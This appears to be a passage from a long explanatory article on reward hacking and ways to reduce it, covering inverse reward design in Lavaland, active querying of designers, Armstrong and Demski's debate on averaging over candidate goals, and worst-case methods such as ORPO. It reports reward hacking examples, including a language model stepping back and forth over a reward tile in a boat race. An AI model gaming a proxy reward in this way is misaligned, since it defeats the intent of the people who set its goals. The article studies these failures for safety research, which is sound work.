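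In a preliminary comparison, the step-by-step version was substantially more robust. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this is because the robot works with a limited number of samples. When it takes the minimum over a whole path, it needs a single sample that penalizes every unfamiliar terrain. Otherwise, a sample that penalizes lava may also give a bonus for mud, and a route through both can look acceptable. Suppose there are four unfamiliar terrains and each sample has an independent, even chance of penalizing each of them. On average, one sample in 16 penalizes all four, so a set of ten has a 48 percent chance of including one. The step-by-step version only needs each terrain to be penalized by at least one sample, and the chance of that is above 99 percent.

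The step-by-step version is also easier to compute, because taking the lowest reward for each cell gives an ordinary reward function that a standard planner can optimize. But the robot may prepare for a combination of penalties that no single candidate goal contains. Both versions also need a reference point on which all the candidates agree, and Hadfield-Menell's first attempt at this kind of planning failed because it lacked one.

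### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in Lavaland, a simulated grid in which the robot moves one cell at a time towards a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The experimenters compared robots that used the method with one that optimized the written reward literally, and recorded the share of runs in which each entered lava.

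The simplest version is about side effects. The robot has a separate feature for each kind of terrain, including lava, although lava never appears in training. The experimenters picked the written weights at random, so a robot that followed them literally would avoid lava only by luck.

Another version tests for reward hacking. The robot has two sensors, and in training both identify every cell correctly. On the test maps, one sensor identifies lava as the target and the other identifies it as grass, so a literal robot may head for the lava. Because the sensors always gave the same readings in training, Alice's formula is equally consistent with a goal that relies on either one. A cell that only one sensor identifies as the target has little value under the worst of these goals, so the cautious robot goes to a cell that both identify as the target.

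Inverse reward design reduced the share of runs that entered lava in both versions, which is encouraging, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the robot as avoiding these failures reliably. But the robot already had either a feature that distinguished lava from everything else or sensors whose disagreement revealed it, and an engineer who had forgotten that lava exists would not have built a lava feature.

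In a harder version, the terrain is therefore hidden. The robot receives 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution that depends on the terrain, and no feature stands for lava. The designer wants to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and one way to do this is to collect 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains and fit a linear formula that predicts the reward from the raw numbers. With this kind of reward, the results were much like those of the simple versions. Many sets of weights lead to the same behaviour on dirt and grass but give different rewards for lava, and the robot avoids cells where the rewards differ.

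The designer can also train a classifier that labels each cell as dirt, grass or target, and then attach rewards to the labels. Every method did much worse in this case. The classifier has no label for lava, so it gives each lava cell one of the other three labels, and on a map with several lava cells it will quite likely label at least one as the target. The cautious robot had an additional problem because the training behaviour came from planning over the labels, which are not a linear function of the 50 numbers. It had to find linear rewards that reproduced this behaviour while also working out how uncertain those rewards were.

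The weak result matters most for practical use because it comes from the set-up closest to the original story, in which Alice trains a system to recognize terrain and bases her reward on its output. Most modern systems also rely on a trained network for perception. If the network has already labelled the lava as a target, caution about rewards comes too late to help much.

Other features of the experiment also favoured the method. Lava covered only 5% of the map, so the robot could usually find a way around it. The experimenters chose the planning procedure after comparing several on the two simple versions. They counted only entries into lava, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly, and one that passed up a pot of gold on unfamiliar ground would have lost nothing. No human designer took part, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left studies with people for later work. The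 model assumes that designers' errors are independent, but real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly.

Hadfield-Menell agreed on AXRP that a designer who realizes the training maps lack a danger should just add it. Inverse reward design is for omissions that nobody has noticed, which are hard to include in an experiment.

### Asking the designer

A robot that goes around lava doesn't learn whether it needed to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to making better use of the robot's uncertainty. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives a method for choosing those questions.

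Their example is an assistant that buys plane tickets. Alice wants cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She first tells the assistant to consider only price, and it picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, the assistant picks a $7 nonstop flight, and she considers the job done. Since the assistant never wrongly picked an overnight flight in training, she forgets to mention them, and later it buys one. Inverse reward design could not determine how Alice feels about flying at night, because it can learn from her final formula only that the $7 flight was the best one available, and a person who knew only that couldn't tell either.

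The active version asks her to choose between two deliberately incomplete formulas that both ignore stops but weigh price against overnight travel differently. One would select an $8 daytime flight and the other a $6 overnight flight. She wants neither flight, but choosing the formula that selects the $8 one reveals that she dislikes flying at night. Comparing inferior options can reveal much more than learning which option is best. With four possible formulas, a perfectly reliable designer who names the best gives one of 4 possible answers, while comparing the formulas two at a time can establish which of 24 possible rankings is hers.

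The system picks the question with the highest expected information gain,

$$\mathcal{H}[\text{answer}] - \mathbb{E}_{r^*}\,\mathcal{H}[\text{answer} \mid r^*],$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term favours questions whose answer the system can't predict. The second penalizes questions that Alice herself would find hard to answer consistently, since her answers to those would be mostly noise. Besides offering a short list of formulas, the system can fix most of the weights and ask her to set one or two, rather like moving a slider.

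Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on two tasks. In one, the system chose among 100 flights with 20 features each. In the other, it moved around a 10 × 10 grid containing 20 objects, some to approach and some to avoid. In 100 new environments, they measured *regret*, which is how much less true reward the system gets than it would from the best possible choice. Small, randomly chosen questions led to lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five rounds, and well-chosen questions reduced it further.

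A further test used true rewards that depended on combinations of features. The system could learn these more complicated goals from questions about simple linear formulas, as long as the goals it treated as possible included them. When it was wrongly limited to linear goals, it became quite certain of its answer and still had high regret, which is a serious problem for a method whose safety depends on uncertainty.

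The simulated designers also made errors at exactly the rate the system assumed, which real people would not do. And the active version does not solve the original problem. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't infer the weight of a feature, such as lava, that is absent from the training environment.

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) addresses this by having the robot keep asking the designer questions after deployment. The robot collects the environments it meets into batches and chooses questions for each batch. The designer answers them separately for every environment, and the robot carries the updated probabilities to the next batch. Until it is sure of the goal, it plans cautiously, either by using the worst sampled reward in each cell or by subtracting a multiple of the reward's variance from its average.

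In simulations on a 12 × 12 grid, the earlier method came close to the best possible performance after about 50 questions about a single environment, but never quite reached it. With batches of ten environments, the robot identified the true reward after one question. The designer has to answer that question ten times, once for each environment, but this is still much less work, because answers about ten different environments are more informative than ten answers about the same one.

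The experiment closest to the lava problem introduced new features with each batch. The robot needed about 40 answers to reach the best performance. While the robot was still very uncertain, the cautious planner's rewards had roughly half the variance of the rewards from a planner that used the average. However, the robot's list had included the new features from the start, with values of zero until the experimenter switched them on. The result shows that a robot can learn how to judge a feature it has never experienced, if someone has given it a way to perceive that feature.

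Liampas acknowledges that a strong penalty on variance can make the robot abandon its task and stay in areas it rates as safe. In an extreme case, the robot might choose an action it is certain will do harm over a useful one with an uncertain reward. The milder penalty achieved higher reward and greater certainty than either the strong penalty or worst-case planning. A program that knew the true reward supplied the answers in these experiments, and a person comparing lists of weights would find the task much harder.

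### Whether the method has reached language models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct application of inverse reward design to language models. The amount of computation required is a likely reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that planning was the bottleneck even on small grids. For a language model, working out the behaviour under each alternative reward formula could require a separate training run. The approximation based on demonstrations avoids those runs but requires a sum over all the answers the model could give.

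Inverse reinforcement learning is now applied to language models, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) surveys its uses. The work closest to inverse reward design is probably *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), by Bou, Patel and colleagues. They compared the answers of a language model trained to be less toxic with those of the original model, and from these pairs they calculated a probability distribution over the rewards that could explain the difference. Comparing answers in pairs requires neither new training runs nor a sum over all possible answers. The distribution narrowed as they added data, and the remaining uncertainty served as a warning about unfamiliar prompts. Training the original model on the average inferred reward reduced toxicity about as much as training on the real reward had.

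The calculation resembles inverse reward design, but Bou and colleagues recover the proxy, which is the reward used in training. In their case, this is the score from a toxicity classifier. If the classifier missed some kind of abuse, a perfect reconstruction would miss it too. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) also reconstructs the training objective from a model's behaviour, and reports the familiar difficulty that several rewards can explain the same behaviour. Inverse reward design would start with the classifier and be used to infer which prompts its developers had in mind.

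Unlike Alice's robot, language models have read about lava, which helps. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave several 2025 models text versions of small grid worlds, some containing lava, without describing the goal or the rewards. The models recognized the lava, but GPT-5-mini still averaged −34, out of a maximum of about 40, on a task in which the layout of the lava changes. In one run it tried to go around the lava but misjudged its own position and moved into it, a mistake that uncertainty about the goal would not have prevented.

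The same experiments include a boat race in which the visible reward comes from crossing arrow tiles, while the intended goal is to complete laps. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one tile. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it acts, worked out from the layout that it should go around the track, and scored 48 on the intended goal. A version without the long reasoning scored −9, and 22 even when Çağatan and Zhao told it to complete laps. So a capable model can sometimes infer the purpose behind a reward without any explicit calculation. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the visible reward, that reward went up, but performance on the intended goal did not improve and in some cases got worse.

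## The view that averaging over possible goals is enough

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have their robot plan for the worst sampled goal because planning for the average would ignore the uncertainty they had calculated. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong defended averaging in a series of posts between 2018 and 2021. He argued that a system that maximizes expected value will avoid extremes without extra caution, provided its designers build in everything they know about human values, including how often people are mistaken about them.

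### Treating an instruction as information

*Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) starts with a robot that crosses a grid to reach a flag and loses 1 point per turn. The robot would run over a baby on the way, so the designer adds a penalty of 100 for that. The robot then steers around the baby and crushes some vases, which the designer also valued but had not mentioned. If the designer added a rule about vases, the robot would probably just damage something else.

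Armstrong would have the robot treat "avoid the baby" as information from a fallible person who has given one example of a larger category. Suppose the robot generalizes from objects people have labelled, and estimates that people value about one in six unfamiliar objects, each at a tenth of the baby's value. Its best route then takes nine turns and crushes two objects, for an expected score of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3.

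People's estimates of what they value are themselves unreliable. In Armstrong's example, people actually value one object in three but start by guessing one in twelve. After some damage they say one in nine, and when reminded that they always guess too low, they settle on one in six. A robot that has watched these corrections can see that they still fall short and go straight to one in three. The estimate makes a real difference to how far the robot will go out of its way:

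| Share of unfamiliar objects that people value | Expected penalty for crushing one | Longest detour worth taking to spare one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 12 | 0.83 | none |
| 1 in 9 | 1.11 | 1 turn |
| 1 in 6 | 1.67 | 1 turn |
| 1 in 3 | 3.33 | 3 turns |

Armstrong thinks that AI designers, unlike employers, can include doubts about their own definition of the goal in the objective they set. A company that wants its manager to make it successful has to reward something it can check, such as the share price, because a vaguer goal would give the manager more opportunities to misbehave. An AI's objective is what the AI itself pursues, so nobody has to be able to measure it.

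The researcher Wei Dai asked how the robot would discover an uncertainty that the designers had left out. Suppose some kind of computation is terrible, but the designers gave it a value of zero and told the AI to be certain of that. It isn't clear what would lead the AI to revise that value. Armstrong replied that his proposal for handling unknown kinds of uncertainty was still aspirational. His example works because the robot already knows which quantity people misjudge, and sees them misjudge it several times in the same direction.

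### Why uncertainty alone produces no caution

The dispute turns on a fact from the two-route example: averaging over the candidates is the same as optimizing their mean. The proof is short. If candidate $r_i$ has probability $p_i$, the average value of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\sum_i p_i V(\pi, r_i) = \sum_i p_i \sum_o P(o \mid \pi)\, r_i(o) = \sum_o P(o \mid \pi) \Big(\sum_i p_i\, r_i(o)\Big) = V(\pi, \bar r),$$

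where $\bar r$ is the mean reward function. The middle step only changes the order of addition.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, prove the same result for tasks in which rewards accumulate over many steps. They train a network to predict rewards from human behaviour. If the network learns the mean reward, a robot that optimizes its predictions does as well as the behaviour allows. This is convenient for them because they don't have to keep track of the separate candidate rewards.

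The equivalence assumes that the robot can't learn more about the goal as it acts. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that if the robot can learn more, optimizing the mean reward straight away is almost always worse, and Armstrong agreed. But once the robot has learned all it can, it again optimizes a fixed function, and the objection called fully updated deference starts from this point.

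Armstrong accepts the calculation and its consequences. In *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), he writes the true reward as $U = V + W$, where $V$ is the proxy and $W$ is its unknown error. If every possible error is exactly as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel and the agent maximizes $V$ as if it were certain that $V$ was the true reward.

*When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) argues that an agent unsure of its goal can be right to pursue only the likelier one. In its example, a robot can move between a left square, a centre square and a right square. The true reward is either 1 for each turn on the left or 1 for each turn on the right, and the robot gives the left a probability of 50.1 percent. The best policy is to go left and stay there forever, even though the other goal is almost as likely. Someone who wants the robot on the right, but doesn't yet know which goal will turn out to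 be more probable, would still choose the rule "pick the likelier goal and stick to it", because it gives them an even chance of the full reward, whereas a robot that alternated would waste turns in the centre.

### What the fear of extremes implies about human values

Even if going to an extreme is right in that example, it seems very wrong elsewhere. Armstrong attributes this to things we know about our values that the example leaves out. For instance, we would not consider a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun equal to one with both. On this view, our fear of Goodhart effects is evidence that our values have many parts, that each part has diminishing returns, and that losing any part completely is very bad.

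Even mild diminishing returns change the robot's behaviour. Suppose that once it has spent $n$ turns on a square, the next turn there is worth $1/(\log n + 1)$ instead of 1. The robot then keeps returning to both squares forever, however unlikely one of the goals is. As in the calculation above, it optimizes a mean reward function, but the mean of candidates with diminishing returns also has diminishing returns.

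*All I know is Goodhart* shows that the fear alone carries some information. Let $\pi_0$ be an ordinary policy and $\pi_V$ the policy that maximizes the proxy. If we believe that $\pi_V$ would be worse by our true standard, then, writing $V(\pi)$ and $W(\pi)$ for the expected values under a policy,

$$W(\pi_0) - W(\pi_V) > V(\pi_V) - V(\pi_0) \ge 0.$$

If an error satisfies this condition, its opposite violates it, so the errors no longer cancel and the agent no longer simply maximizes the proxy. The condition also becomes stricter for more powerful agents, which can push the proxy higher. However, a reader objected that the condition implies almost nothing about other policies with nearly as high a proxy score, so the agent could choose one of those instead. The reply was that one bit of information can't help much.

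*Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018), an earlier post by Armstrong, shows how much more a designer can do by including the shape of human values. An agent has a budget of 1,000 to divide among 1,005 variables, and putting $x$ into a variable raises it to $\sqrt{x}$. People care about 5 known variables and 100 of the others, but the agent doesn't know which 100. Some of the unknown variables are "stiff", meaning that they take far more of the budget to raise.

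If the agent maximizes the mean of the 5 known variables, it raises each to about 14 and leaves everything else at zero. If it instead maximizes the expected mean of all 105 variables that matter, it raises the known ones to roughly 8 and most of the unknown ones to about 0.8. But it hardly raises the stiff variables, and people probably care about some of those.

Armstrong then changes the utility to the lowest value among the 105 variables that matter, since losing any of them would be serious. The agent still maximizes an expected value. With few stiff variables, it spends mainly on the others and accepts the risk that a stiff one matters. With 40 stiff variables, there is roughly a 99 percent chance that at least one matters, so the agent has to protect all 1,005. This very cautious behaviour comes entirely from the utility function. Armstrong acknowledges that someone must supply the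 list of variables, and that the example doesn't cover variables that people might want to be either high or low.

*When Goodharting is optimal* ends with the conditions under which Armstrong thinks we needn't unduly fear Goodhart effects. The agent must average over the candidate goals instead of optimizing the most probable one. Designers must put the candidates on comparable scales, since otherwise the agent will spend most of its effort on a reward that is easy to push to enormous values. They must also include any diminishing returns. Finally, the true goal must be among the candidates, and its probability must not be lowered because it is complicated. Armstrong considers this last condition the hardest to ensure, and learning methods that favour simple functions make it harder.

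The robot's choice also depends on whether good compromises exist. In one variant of the left–right example, the robot can go to a square worth 0.7 under the left goal and 0.5 under the right goal. That square's average value is 0.60, compared with 0.501 for staying on the left, so the robot compromises. In another variant, a square is worth 1.5 under the left goal and −0.1 under the right goal. The average is 0.70, so the robot goes there even though this is harmful if the right goal is the true one.

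### The average compared with the minimum

*Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021) compares averaging directly with worst-case optimization. Armstrong sorts the variables into three groups: those that may be valuable ($a$), those that may be necessary for anything to have value, such as the existence of conscious minds ($b$), and those that may be disastrous if they fall too low ($c$). A candidate $\sigma$ specifies which variables in each group really matter, and its utility is

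$$U_\sigma = \Big(\sum_{a \in \sigma} a\Big) \prod_{b \in \sigma} H(b) \; - \sum_{c \in \sigma} e^{-c}.$$

$H(b)$ is 1 if $b$ is above zero and 0 otherwise, so losing a single necessary variable wipes out the whole first term.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 possible variables are necessary and the agent has no idea which. If one of the 1,000 falls below zero, the average loses 1 percent of its first term, which the agent will accept only for a large enough gain elsewhere. An agent that maximizes the minimum over all candidates treats the same event as a total loss. But the two agents respond to possible disasters in much the same way, because the penalty grows so quickly that even a small probability of it dominates the average.

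Maximizing the minimum can also lead to terrible choices. If one possibly necessary variable is already below zero, some candidate goal assigns the world no positive value, and improving the valuable variables can't raise the minimum. The agent would then give up nearly all of their value for a minuscule chance of restoring the fallen variable, even if that variable almost certainly doesn't matter.

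Armstrong's general argument is that anyone who prefers the minimum should have a reason, and the designer can build that reason into the average. If averaging risks a particular disaster, the designer can decide how much avoiding it is worth and adjust the candidates accordingly. Armstrong describes the argument as not fully proven and admits that he compared a carefully built average with a crude minimum. The argument also works best when designers can defend the number they put on their worry, which is hard for unfamiliar terrain like that in the two-route example.

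In a comment on *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, a reader described a case that favours the minimum. A vehicle must cross ground where an opponent has hidden landmines. We can't predict the opponent's choices, but we know they want to hit the vehicle. Under game theory, we should plan for the worst distribution of mines, because the opponent will look for it. A strong optimizer may search for a designer's oversights almost as thoroughly as an enemy would, even though nobody hides them on purpose.

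### Demski's reply

Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, once claimed that Bayesian reasoning overcomes the winner's curse, the simplest form of Goodhart's law. He withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), a reply to Armstrong. He asks why a weighted average of slightly wrong functions would be safe to optimize if a single one is dangerous, since the average is also slightly wrong. The average may withstand more optimization before it fails, but he sees no reason why it wouldn't eventually fail about as badly.

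The theorems in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* support Demski insofar as they apply to any proxy, including a mean. But averaging can remove some errors. Take ten equally probable candidates, each of which correctly gives the best state a reward of 0.9 but wrongly gives one worthless state a reward of 1. A strong optimizer given any one of them would bring about the worthless state. If each candidate is wrong about a different state, the mean reward for each of those states is only 0.1, and the optimizer chooses the best state. If all ten are wrong about the same state, its mean reward is 1 and averaging doesn't help. So Demski's intuition is right when the candidates share an error, but too pessimistic when their errors are independent.

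He also asks how probable the true goal must be. Suppose all rewards run from 0 to 1 and the true one has probability $w$. An outcome that is worst for the true goal and best for every other candidate has an average reward of $1 - w$, while one that is best for the true goal and worst for the rest has an average of $w$. Only a probability above one half rules out the first outcome in every case. The probabilities set the rate at which the agent trades one goal against another, but they do not reserve a share of the world's resources for each. If paperclip-staple hybrids are inefficient enough, an agent unsure whether people want paperclips or staples will make only one of these products, rather than some of each.

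Demski grants that maximizing the average would be the best strategy if the true goal were a random draw from the agent's distribution. His remaining objection is that a real system's distribution will be a rough approximation, while the usual guarantees for Bayesian learning require one of the hypotheses to be exactly true. He would at least want the system to be *calibrated*, meaning that its estimates are not systematically too high or too low. If options with scores above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, a calibrated system learns to lower such scores, but an ordinary Bayesian system may not. Even calibration depends on seeing similar cases many times, so it offers little protection in extreme situations that the system has rarely or never encountered.

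Marklund and colleagues prove a result that seems to make matters worse for averaging. They show that, under certain conditions, a capable agent with a fixed reward function stays above their safety threshold only if that function contains at least

$$\frac{1}{p} \times D$$

bits of information about the true reward. Here $p$ is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over environments, and $D$ grows as safe outcomes become rarer. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case some are out of reach. The theorem assumes that the reward for one outcome gives no information about the reward for another, although they extend it to clusters of outcomes that share a reward.

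A mean reward function that is computed once and never updated is a fixed reward function, so the theorem covers it. But the theorem doesn't cover an agent that keeps revising its average as it learns about the world. If such an agent's initial probabilities are right, it can't do worse on average than the best policy available to someone who knows nothing, because it can still choose that policy. The world may be in a good state partly because people made it so, and an agent can use that state as evidence about what they want. Armstrong's position is compatible with the theorem, but it requires accurate probabilities, which Demski doubts anyone can supply.

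### What each side would have to show

Armstrong agreed in the discussion of *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that the true goal must be among the candidates. His own research defined human preferences as the output of a specified process, so a large enough set of candidates would include the true goal by definition. He added that the system needn't foresee every future problem, as long as it would recognize one when it arose. Demski preferred methods that work even if no candidate is exactly right, partly because he doubted that people have an exact utility function.

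Armstrong answered that the one-half threshold applies only if the true reward is roughly linear in resources. If the reward falls steeply when a key variable is lost, he expects the damage to be limited. But if all rewards run from 0 to 1, Demski's arithmetic holds whatever their shape. Armstrong's answer works if the candidate goals overlap, so that an outcome that ruins the true goal also ruins many of the others. Demski thinks some overlap is likely because plausible candidates must all fit the same evidence about people. That shared evidence could also give them the same mistakes.

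To win the argument, Armstrong would need a learning method that gives enough probability to the true goal, or to candidates very close to it, in situations where nobody has provided examples. The grid world and the 1,005 variables don't test this, because he chose the possibilities himself. Demski would need to show that the failures he describes are likely, not just possible. He suspects that a strong optimizer will look for unfamiliar plans, where the candidates differ most and a plan can score well on average while scoring badly on a few of them. But he acknowledges that nobody can calculate the odds without further assumptions about what highly optimized outcomes look like. He also mentions an alternative that never entirely sacrifices a candidate. It raises each reward to the power of its candidate's probability and multiplies the results, so a zero for any candidate makes the total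 zero.

Missing variables cause the least disagreement. Armstrong writes that Goodhart's problem "will always remain if we miss some of the key variables". If an AI's target includes only economic output and human survival, no average over functions of those two will make it protect happiness. Armstrong therefore turned to how a system could add new variables to its model as it learns more.

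## The view that the agent should plan for the worst plausible goal

Worst-case planning avoids the dispute over probabilities because it needs only the candidate goals. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the idea in the 1940s. He treated a decision under uncertainty as a game against nature and recommended the option whose worst result is least bad. His rule, *maximin*, is the worst-case optimization that led the robot to take route A in the two-route example.

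In 1951 another statistician, Leonard Savage, proposed comparing regrets instead. An option's regret under a candidate goal is how much less it scores than the best option under that goal. *Minimax regret* picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| True cost of a step on the new terrain | Regret of route A | Regret of route B | Regret of staying put |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
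| 3 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 50 | 0 | 92 | 8 |
| Largest regret | 6 | 92 | 14 |

Both rules choose route A here, but they can disagree. Suppose the designer adds a candidate under which every step subtracts 2 from the score, whatever the terrain. Under this candidate, route A scores −4, route B scores 8 and staying put scores 0. A maximin robot now stays put, but a minimax-regret robot still takes route A, because its largest regret is 12, compared with 14 for staying put.

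Minimax regret is less likely to lead to inaction, since doing nothing counts as a loss when a good route exists. However, the robot's choice can then depend on options it would never take. Adding a third route worth 20 under the new candidate and −100 under the others would raise the largest regret of route A to 24, but that of staying put only to 20. The robot would therefore stay at home, even though it would always reject the third route.

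The decision theorists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a compromise between maximin and averaging in 1989. Their rule, *maxmin expected utility*, scores each option by its lowest expected value across a set of probability distributions. It explains a common preference that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mix, whether they are betting on red or black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn justifies both preferences, but they make sense if people assume the worst mix for each bet.

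The rule also helps a robot that can't decide whether a cost of 50 has a 3 percent or a 10 percent chance. If the only other possible cost is 1, route B is worth 11.1 at 3 percent and 4.2 at 10 percent. A robot that keeps both estimates uses the lower value, 4.2, and takes route A. The rule is the same as averaging when the set contains only one distribution, and the same as maximin when it contains every distribution. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter applied similar pessimism to beliefs about how the world works. None of these rules determines what belongs in the set.

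### Goals that correlate with the proxy

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew their candidate goals from those that would explain the designer's formula. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy suggests another set of candidates, made up of all the reward functions that have a given correlation with the proxy under a reference policy.

To state this precisely, let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in situation $s$ taking action $a$, with later moments counting for less. This is the policy's *occupancy measure*, and the policy's expected reward is

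$$V(\pi, R) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

Capital $R$ now stands for a reward function, and $r$ for a correlation. We can rescale the proxy so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and call the result $P$. If we rescale the true reward in the same way, the correlation is

$$r = \sum_{s,a} \mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)\,P(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

In this notation, reward hacking means that $r$ is positive and a policy optimized for the proxy has $V(\pi,R) < V(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},R)$. In the traffic simulator, for example, cars that optimize average speed block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop there for long, so this behaviour hardly affects the correlation. A definition that limited the proxy's error in every situation would exclude proxies like this one, which a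 designer might reasonably choose.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a policy improves the true reward. Let $m = V(\pi,P)$ be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, and let

$$D = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)}$$

be the *χ² divergence* (chi-squared divergence) between the two occupancy measures. Then, in standard deviations of the true reward,

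$$V(\pi,R)-V(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},R) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(m-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,D}\Big),$$

provided that the policy does only things that the reference policy sometimes does. Their training method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), accordingly maximizes the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{D}$. In the proxy's original units, $\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. The better the proxy, the smaller the penalty.

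ORPO's penalty differs in two ways from the KL penalty that developers usually apply to language models. First, the KL penalty compares what two policies do in each situation, while ORPO also compares the situations they end up in. A controller that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy would stay close to it under the KL penalty, but the patient's blood glucose may drift far outside the healthy range. Second, the χ² divergence grows much faster than the KL divergence when a policy does things the reference policy rarely does. If a policy always gives an answer that the reference policy gives one time in 100, the KL divergence is 4.6 and $\sqrt{D}$ is 9.9. If the reference policy gives that answer one time in 10,000, they are 9.2 and 100.

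### Finding the worst goal in the set

ORPO maximizes a lower bound, which may be well below the worst result that the correlation allows. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, by Liu, Sun and Zheng, gives a formula for the worst result itself. After rescaling, every candidate has the form

$$R = rP + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;Q,$$

where $Q$ has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and no correlation with the proxy. Rescaling loses nothing, since shifting or stretching a reward function doesn't change which policy is best. The policy's expected reward is therefore

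$$r\,m + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;V(\pi,Q).$$

The first term is the same for every candidate, so the worst candidate is the one with the lowest $V(\pi,Q)$. An adversary would make $Q$ negative wherever the policy goes more often than the reference policy and positive wherever it goes less often. The adversary's power depends on how much the two policies' behaviour differs, which is $D$, less the part of that difference that lies in the direction of the proxy, which is $m^2$. The lowest possible $V(\pi,Q)$ is $-\sqrt{D-m^2}$, and the *max-min* objective is

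$$\max_\pi\;\; r\,m-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{D-m^2}.$$

For example, suppose the reference policy takes a slow road 50 percent of the time, a fast road 49 percent and an unusual shortcut 1 percent. The proxy is −1 for the slow road and +1 for the other two. Only two rescaled reward functions have a correlation of $r = 0.8$ with this proxy.

| | Proxy | First candidate | Second candidate | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
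| Slow road | −1 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Fast road | 1 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Shortcut | 1 | −5.14 | 6.74 | −5.14 |

The shortcut may be very bad or very good, and the proxy contains no information about which. If the two candidate goals are equally likely, the fast road and the shortcut both have an average value of 0.80. The average is just the proxy multiplied by 0.8, because the errors cancel as they did in Armstrong's calculation. If the proxy rated the shortcut even slightly higher, a robot that followed the proxy literally and one that averaged over the candidate goals would both take the shortcut every time.

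The max-min robot takes the fast road 98 percent of the time and the shortcut 2 percent. This policy is worth 0.80 under either candidate. It gives up the slow road, where the proxy is low, and keeps the other two in the same proportions as the reference policy. ORPO's formula guarantees only 0.50 for the same policy.

The theorem for the max-min method guarantees that the policy improves on the reference policy by at least the value of the objective. It assumes that the true reward is in the candidate set and, as with ORPO, that the policy does only what the reference policy sometimes does. If the true correlation is higher than the designer assumed, the guarantee still holds for any policy that raises the proxy. Copying the reference policy gives an objective of 0, so perfect optimization would always find a policy with a guaranteed improvement of at least 0.

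Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any correlation between 0 and 1 there is an environment where some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward, yet their formula gives no policy a positive lower bound on improvement in the true reward. A designer who relied on the bound alone would miss the improvement.

### States that the reference policy never visits

If the reference policy took the shortcut only once in 10,000 trips, its value under the worst candidate would be about −59. The rarer the shortcut, the lower this value can go without changing the correlation. If the reference policy never takes the shortcut, the shortcut's value has no effect on the correlation, so the worst case is unbounded.

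Like inverse reward design, this method doesn't require the designer to list dangers. A reference policy that has only ever crossed dirt and grass is enough to rule out lava. It also rules out the pot of gold, because the method forbids unfamiliar states whether they are good or bad. Its guarantee is relative to the reference policy, so if that policy regularly does harm, the method may not remove that harm.

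In practice, a system also has to recognize when a state is unfamiliar. In large environments, both methods estimate the ratio $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with a *discriminator*, a neural network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that the original ORPO software barely trained this network. In the traffic environment, its error stayed near 1.4, about what guessing would give. With more training, the ORPO policy spent 0.018 percent of its time in states flagged as new, down from 0.038 percent, and the max-min policy spent none.

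In the pandemic and glucose simulations, the discriminator flagged no new states for any policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng suspect that the discriminator may have been unable to recognize rare events. If so, the rule against unfamiliar states would not have protected against such events.

This difficulty doesn't arise for chatbots when each task is a single prompt and answer, because developers can calculate the ratio from the probabilities that the two models assign to the answer. These probabilities are normally above zero for any text, so the method heavily penalizes strange answers but doesn't forbid them.

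### What happened in simulation

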